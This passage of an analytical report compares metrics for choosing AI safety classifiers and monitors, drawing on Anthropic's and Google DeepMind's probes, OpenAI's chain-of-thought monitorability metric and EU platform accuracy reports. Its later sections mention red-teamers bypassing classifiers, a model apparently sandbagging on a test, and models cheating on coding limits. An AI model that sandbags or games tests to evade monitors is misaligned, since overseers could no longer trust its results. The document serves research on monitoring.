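
| Candidates | Expected best accuracy, unrelated errors | Expected best accuracy, correlated errors |
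|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 90.7% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 92.4% | 91.2% |

An ordinary McNemar's test doesn't correct for this, because it assumes that the developer chose the two models before seeing the results. If a developer compares 20 candidates that are no better than the current classifier, and each independently has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better, the chance that at least one does is about 40%.

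*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) measured how often such apparent gains disappear. It tested model updates on five collections of datasets, one of them clinical, using mostly conventional models such as ensembles of decision trees. A simple rule accepted the best candidate whenever it scored higher than the current model on the validation data. On separate data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates did not outperform the current model. This share was 38% to 64% when the validation gain was at most 0.5 percentage points, and 0% to 4% when the gain was above two points.

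His alternative divides the labelled data into three parts. It selects a candidate using two parts and tests it on the third, rotating until each part has been used for testing. It then pools the test results and accepts the update only if the bootstrap lower bound on the gain exceeds a fixed margin. The share of accepted updates that were not real improvements fell to between 0% and 1.7%.

The evidence comes from one researcher evaluating his own method. A strict margin will also reject many real improvements, since at least 36% of the updates with very small validation gains were real improvements. Sunaryono counts a tie as a failure because replacing a model takes resources. The procedure would therefore reject every improvement that accuracy hides if accuracy were the metric, so the operator has to choose a suitable metric first.

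### A selection procedure

An operator can combine these results in the following procedure.

1. Choose the measure before looking at the candidates, and base it on the decision. This could be the catch rate at the permitted false-alarm rate, the number of harmful items among the logs that reviewers can read, or the average cost over plausible cost ratios. Accuracy is suitable if the threshold is fixed and both errors cost the same.
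2. Set aside labelled items for the final judgement, and use the rest for calibrating and choosing. Keep items from the same account or conversation together, so that near-copies don't appear on both sides. Use cross-validation if there are too few labels for a separate calibration set.
3. If the measure uses probabilities, calibrate every candidate in the same way before comparing them. If the operator won't be able to calibrate the classifier in use, compare the raw scores.
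4. Include the current classifier and some trivial policies: flagging everything, flagging nothing, and giving every item the same probability. Investigate any candidate that does worse than a trivial policy or has an AUROC below 0.5.
5. Choose the candidate with the best result on the selection data. When the goal is fewer errors and the data are limited, check AUROC too, since it may be less affected by chance. If several candidates are too close to separate, take the one that costs least to run.
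6. Compare the chosen candidate with the current classifier once, on the items set aside in step 2. Use paired differences in the chosen measure, and replace the current classifier only if the lower end of the confidence interval exceeds the smallest gain that would justify the cost of switching.
7. Before relying on the new classifier, check its threshold on recent traffic. A limit of 5% on one benchmark became 16% to 20% on another, so the operator may have to set the threshold again.

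Step 6 can require a large test set. If one classifier is right and the other wrong on 2% of items, and their accuracy differs by half a percentage point, the operator needs about 6,300 items for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With fewer items, the operator will often have to keep the current classifier or accept that the choice is partly a guess.

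## Evidence from classifiers and monitors in use

The weakest evidence about how companies choose classifiers is a developer's account of the metrics it used. Measurements on live traffic are stronger because they show how a classifier behaves with real users. The strongest evidence would show that selecting by one metric instead of another reduced missed harms or false alarms in live use. Anthropic has published live measurements, and Google DeepMind has described an offline case in which a new metric changed the ranking of its candidates. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the large online platforms do not appear to have published evidence of the strongest kind.

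### Low-cost monitors at Anthropic

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham and colleagues studied whether monitors that reuse the main model's computations could replace separate classifiers. They plotted log-space AUROC, the average catch rate at low false-alarm rates, against compute used. The monitors were meant to recognise prompts seeking information about biological weapons. The team trained them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested them on about 6,500 harmful prompts, 2,500 of which came from red-teamers.

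| Monitor | Cost (main model = 100) | Log-space AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1 | below a separate classifier costing 0.6 |
| Probe on a moving average, taking the highest value | 0.1 | between separate classifiers costing 2 and 9 |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3 | between separate classifiers costing 2 and 9 |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | 4.25 | similar to a separate classifier costing 25 |

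Most of these costs for the reused computations are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture confidential.

Classifiers with only their last layers retrained had a much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers with the same log-space AUROC on the test set. A team that selected by validation loss might therefore have rejected one of the best options that use little compute. This mismatch may come more from the data than from the metric, since the test set contained kinds of prompts that the training data lacked. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that the partly retrained classifiers did better on these prompts because they were built on a larger model.

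The researchers also tested cascades whose second stage was the classifier that uses the most compute. If the first monitor uses 0.1 units of compute and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier that uses 100, the average for a harmless prompt is 0.1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.1 units. The best cascades cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss in performance. All of these results come from stored prompts, some of which red-teamers wrote while attacking other classifiers.

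### Refusal rates on live traffic

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues set each candidate's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations, then compared how many harmful replies each missed in about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. A linear probe missed fewer than the smaller of two separate classifiers and only slightly more than the larger one, which was built on Claude Haiku 4.5.

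The probe also flagged benign scientific requests more often. The WildChat comparison couldn't show this because all the candidates were set to the same refusal rate there. A chemist might find the probe much more annoying than the average user would. An operator who compares catch rates at a fixed false-alarm rate therefore also needs to check false alarms among the users most likely to encounter them.

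Averaging the log-odds of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the larger classifier with the smaller one, which takes more compute. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the larger classifier missed. Evaluating monitors separately doesn't show how well they complement each other. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test set, which makes the results look somewhat better than they should, but equal weights were nearly as good for the best pair.

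The paper compares four complete systems and measures their compute relative to the oldest. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities ÷ red-teaming attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 ÷ 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 2 ÷ 226,000 | 0.038% |
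| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 ÷ 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 ÷ 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of this traffic to the second classifier.

These measurements are useful, but a refusal rate is not a false-alarm rate, because some refusals are correct. It also doesn't measure misses, so a classifier that flags nothing would score a perfect 0%. Anthropic relied on red-teaming to look for misses.

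On refusal rate alone, the cascade of two classifiers would have been the better choice, because it refuses about 360 exchanges in a million while the production system refuses about 500. But the production system needs only an eighth of the compute, and red-teamers found fewer vulnerabilities in it per attempt. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the production system's additional compute at about 1%.

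The evidence that the production system is more robust is weaker than it looks from the table. If attempts are independent, one discovery in 198,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the measured rates of all three other systems. If the production system and the previous generation had the same true rate, there would be about a 15% chance of a result at least this favourable to the production system. The real uncertainty is larger because attempts by the same person are not independent.

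In the table above, refusals fell from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. This is a fairer comparison than the one Cunningham and colleagues also make between the 0.05% refusal rate and 0.38% for Anthropic's original system, which would imply a reduction of almost 90%. The 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) was the increase in refusals, not the refusal rate. It was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations and amounts to about 19 of them. Anthropic stated in its announcement of that system that the increase was not statistically significant.

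### A new weight for misses at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's probes look for prompts that ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes how the team chose them with a single number, a weighted average of error rates on several datasets:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) ÷ sum of weights.

The team weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts at 50 and the miss rate on attacks at 5. It weighted the false-alarm rate on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks at 2, because it considered occasional mistakes on those questions acceptable.

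These weights apply to error rates, and ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks, so the weights don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. If a fraction π of prompts are attacks, a ratio of 50 to 5 means that a miss counts as (1 − π)/(10π) times as bad as a false alarm. That is about 100 times as bad if one prompt in a thousand is an attack, and about ten times if one in a hundred is.

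The team first gave misses a weight of 1. This kept false alarms low but led to extremely high miss rates, so they raised the weight to 5. The next table shows the effect on the type of probe they selected for further study. Both columns use the same probe design, but the team used the weighted error to choose the threshold and which trained copy to keep.

| Error rate on test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
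|---|---|---|
| False alarms, short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, long ordinary prompts | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Misses, short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses, long attacks | 10.0% | 3.0% |
| Misses, attacks spread over several turns | 39.4% | 26.3% |

The new weight roughly halved misses on short attacks and more than tripled false alarms on ordinary prompts. This is the closest any of these developers comes to showing that a metric changed the result. But the comparison was offline, and the new probe is better only for an operator who accepts the extra false alarms. The team also changed the weight because it had already decided that misses were too common.

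The new weight also moved Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, from eighth to first in the paper's ranking. The model has no adjustable threshold and made the same errors under both weights, so its own verdicts contributed little to the rise.

The size of the change is uncertain because the printed totals don't match the stated weights. The totals match the individual error rates only if each of the five sets of attacks has a weight of 2 where the stated weight is 5, and 0.4 where it is 1. With the stated weights, the new weight still moves Flash from third place to first, but it favours Flash much less than in the printed rankings.

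For each type of probe, the team trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest weighted error on validation data. On test data, the selected copy's error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the median copy's, though for one type it was slightly higher. Choosing a better type of probe mattered more, as the best type's error was 3.9 points lower than a simple linear probe's.

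The researchers passed over one variant of their selected probe that had a lower test error, 2.50% against 2.64%, because its results varied much more between training runs. They also tried a hard limit on the false-alarm rate but found the results confusing, because small changes could make an acceptable candidate unacceptable.

Google used these findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. The paper doesn't report how often the probes flag live traffic, so outsiders can't tell whether the false-alarm rates in the table hold for real users.

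### The headline metric for gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models let developers classify content under policies they write themselves. The main metric in OpenAI's technical report on the models is multi-policy accuracy. The model receives several policies at once, and an item counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every policy.

Multi-policy accuracy can hide even more improvement than ordinary accuracy. Suppose a model judges 100 items under five policies and gets all five verdicts wrong on 50 items and all five right on the rest. A new version corrects four of the five verdicts on each of the 50 failed items. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 250 to 50, but multi-policy accuracy stays at 50% because each of those items still has one wrong verdict.

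Low multi-policy accuracy can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model is right 90% of the time under each of five policies, and its errors are independent, it scores only 0.9⁵, or 59%. The metric suits a developer who needs every verdict on an item to be right. Like ordinary accuracy, it doesn't separate misses from false alarms or show how the model would perform at another threshold.

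### Comparing how well models' reasoning can be monitored

OpenAI also uses monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The company wants to know whether this reasoning becomes more or less informative from one model to the next, so its metric should not change just because one model misbehaves more often than another.

F1 fails this requirement because, as shown earlier, it depends on prevalence. *CoT monitorability*, a blog post written with feedback from an OpenAI researcher, describes a hypothetical monitor that catches 99% of misbehaviour and passes 99% of benign behaviour for every model. Its F1 is 0.99 for a model that misbehaves in 90% of cases and 0.66 for one that misbehaves in 1%. (The post gives the second value as 0.33, but its formula gives 0.66.) Someone comparing the two values might conclude that the better-behaved model is harder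 to monitor.

A monitor's accuracy depends on how often the model misbehaves, unless the monitor is equally good at recognising misbehaviour and acceptable behaviour. A monitor that catches 60% of misbehaviour and raises no false alarms is 64% accurate on a model that misbehaves in 90% of cases and 99.6% accurate on one that misbehaves in 1%.

OpenAI instead multiplies the catch rate by the share of benign items left unflagged. It calls the product g-mean² because multiplying the two rates gives the square of their geometric mean. In the accuracy example, both models score 0.60 × 1.0 = 0.60. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

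The product does not depend on prevalence, but it also does not show which kind of error a monitor makes. A monitor that catches 64% of misbehaviour with no false alarms scores 0.64, and so does one that catches 80% but flags 20% of benign items. The better choice for an operator depends on prevalence, as the next table shows for two sets of items.

| | 100 harmful, 100 benign | 100 harmful, 9,900 benign |
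|---|---|---|
| Catches 64%, flags no benign items | 36 misses, 0 false alarms | 36 misses, 0 false alarms |
| Catches 80%, flags 20% of benign items | 20 misses, 20 false alarms | 20 misses, 1,980 false alarms |
| Second monitor is better if a miss is at least this many times as bad | 1.25 | about 124 |

The property that makes g-mean² useful for comparing models therefore makes it unsuitable for choosing a monitor to deploy. An operator needs the two rates separately, along with estimates of prevalence and how bad each error is. G-mean² is also calculated only from verdicts, so it stays the same when scores improve without changing any verdicts.

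Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's code for the metric and many of its tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. OpenAI promised to report results for future reasoning models as long as monitoring the chain of thought remains an important part of its safety strategy, and it added results for several older models to their documentation. Publishing the code and results makes OpenAI's measurements easier to check, but it doesn't show that the metric has led to better monitors.

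Guan and colleagues also found that noise had produced a misleading result. Some of their tests give a model the same question 30 times with a change to the prompt, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. If the change makes a certain answer more common, the monitor should be able to tell from the reasoning that the change influenced the answer. OpenAI originally kept every question for which the answer became more common in the sample. But even when the hint has no effect, the answer becomes more common about half the time by chance.

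During one training run, the model's reasoning appeared to become harder to monitor on a test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The researchers concluded that in many cases the model wasn't sandbagging, so the monitor had lost points for failing to detect sandbagging that hadn't happened.

The new rule uses 60% of each question's samples to determine whether the effect is large enough to count, and the rest to calculate the score. This prevents the same lucky samples from both qualifying a question and inflating its measured effect. Under this rule, fewer than 10% of questions qualified in the later stages of training, so OpenAI no longer reports a score for those stages.

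Critics who reran some of the tests described further problems in an August 2026 post on an AI safety forum. They tested three open models on three sets of questions. On average, 16% to 24% of questions qualified in two of the sets, but only 3% to 5% did in the third. Different questions qualify for different models, so two models' scores may be based on different questions. This weakens the metric as a way to compare models, which is the purpose OpenAI designed it for.

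The critics also questioned the labels in a coding test that sets limits on a program's length or running time. The limits are meant to be impossible to meet, so the test treats any program that passes as evidence of cheating. But one model wrote a valid program of 93 characters when the limit was 96. In other cases, the model gave a plausible reason for changing a limit that looked like a typing error. When the critics counted only clear cheating, the monitor's score on the length tests rose by about 17 percentage points. They used one model and one person's classification of its behaviour, so the size of the change may not be typical, but it shows that a monitor's score can depend heavily on what evaluators count as misbehaviour.

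### Accuracy in platform reports

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to report on their use of automated content moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the automated systems. Article 42 requires very large platforms and search engines to break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

The reporting template the European Commission adopted in 2024 is more specific. Services use it to report accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content, and to describe how they calculated these figures. But Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that neither the law nor the template defines accuracy. All three work at Meta, which has to file such reports, and their paper is purely theoretical.

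They describe three ways to meet the requirement. A platform can report the share of its automated decisions that it didn't overturn after a complaint. It can estimate precision by having reviewers check a random sample of decisions. Or it can describe its accuracy in words, without giving a figure to check. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis by Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2026), who found that platforms' reports used different labels, including "automation overturn rate", "specific accuracy" and "error rate". Two platforms' figures may therefore not be comparable even if both follow the template.

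Suppose a platform automatically removes 100,000 posts a year and 5,000 of the removals are wrong, so its precision is 95%. Suppose also that only users whose posts were wrongly removed complain, and that the platform grants every complaint.

| | Wrong removals | Share of affected users who complain | Removals overturned | Precision | Share not overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5,000 | 40% | 2,000 | 95% | 98% |
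| Year 2 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 95% | 99.5% |
| Year 3 | 8,000 | 10% | 800 | 92% | 99.2% |

In the second year, the platform moves its complaint form to a page that is harder to find. Fewer users complain, and reported "accuracy" rises from 98% to 99.5% although the classifier hasn't changed. The classifier makes 60% more wrong removals in the third year than in the first, but the reported figure is still higher. The platform could also raise the figure by rejecting more complaints.

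A random sample avoids this problem, but it gives imprecise results for languages with few removals. If reviewers check 100 removals and the true precision is 95%, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Reviewers may also misread the policy in the same way as the people who trained the classifier, and a larger sample wouldn't reveal that.

Complaints can still establish a minimum number of errors. The platform concedes that each removal it overturns was wrong, so it made at least that many wrong removals. If the platform in the example had promised a precision of at least 99%, the 2,000 overturned removals in the first year would show that it had broken the promise. The 500 in the second year wouldn't show whether it had kept the promise.

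This reasoning holds only if the complaints concern the same removals that the promise covers and the platform judges them by the original evidence and standard. Some reversals may also be mistakes or gestures of goodwill. The promise allows at most 1,000 genuine reversals, so the conclusion for the first year would hold unless more than half of that year's reversals were mistakes or goodwill. The law doesn't require platforms to set such a target in advance, so there is usually no promise to check.

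Recall is harder to measure, because a platform has to find harmful posts that its classifier left up. Confirmed user reports can set an upper limit. If the platform removes 100,000 posts automatically and later confirms 10,000 reports of harmful posts it missed, its recall can't exceed 100,000 ÷ 110,000, or 91%. This limit holds only if the 100,000 include every harmful post within the figure's scope that the platform removed by other means.

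The European Commission's totals show that platforms have plenty of such data. In the first two years of the law, users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes and overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Users choose which decisions to contest, so neither percentage is an error rate for all moderation. The totals also combine many platforms and don't separate classifiers by how developers selected them, so they can't show whether selecting classifiers by a different metric would have produced fewer errors.

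### What a direct test would require

A company could test whether the choice of metric matters by selecting two monitors from the same candidates, one by AUROC and the other by its catch rate at a fixed flag rate. It would run both in shadow mode on the same live traffic. Suppose each monitor flags 5,000 of ten million exchanges, with 3,000 flagged by both, so that each flags 2,000 the other doesn't.

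As in the paired comparisons described earlier, reviewers would need to label only the 4,000 exchanges on which the monitors disagree, without knowing which monitor flagged each one. If 60 of the exchanges flagged only by the monitor selected for its catch rate are harmful, and 20 of those flagged only by the other monitor are, the first monitor catches 40 more harmful exchanges and raises 40 fewer false alarms. At two minutes per exchange, the labelling would take about 133 hours.

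One such result could still be luck, so the company would have to repeat the selection with newly trained candidates. A shadow deployment also can't show how people change their behaviour once a monitor starts refusing requests. To find that out, the company would have to let each monitor act on a randomly chosen group of accounts and compare the harm that got through. That harm is difficult to measure, and the experiment may be unacceptable if one monitor is expected to miss serious attacks.
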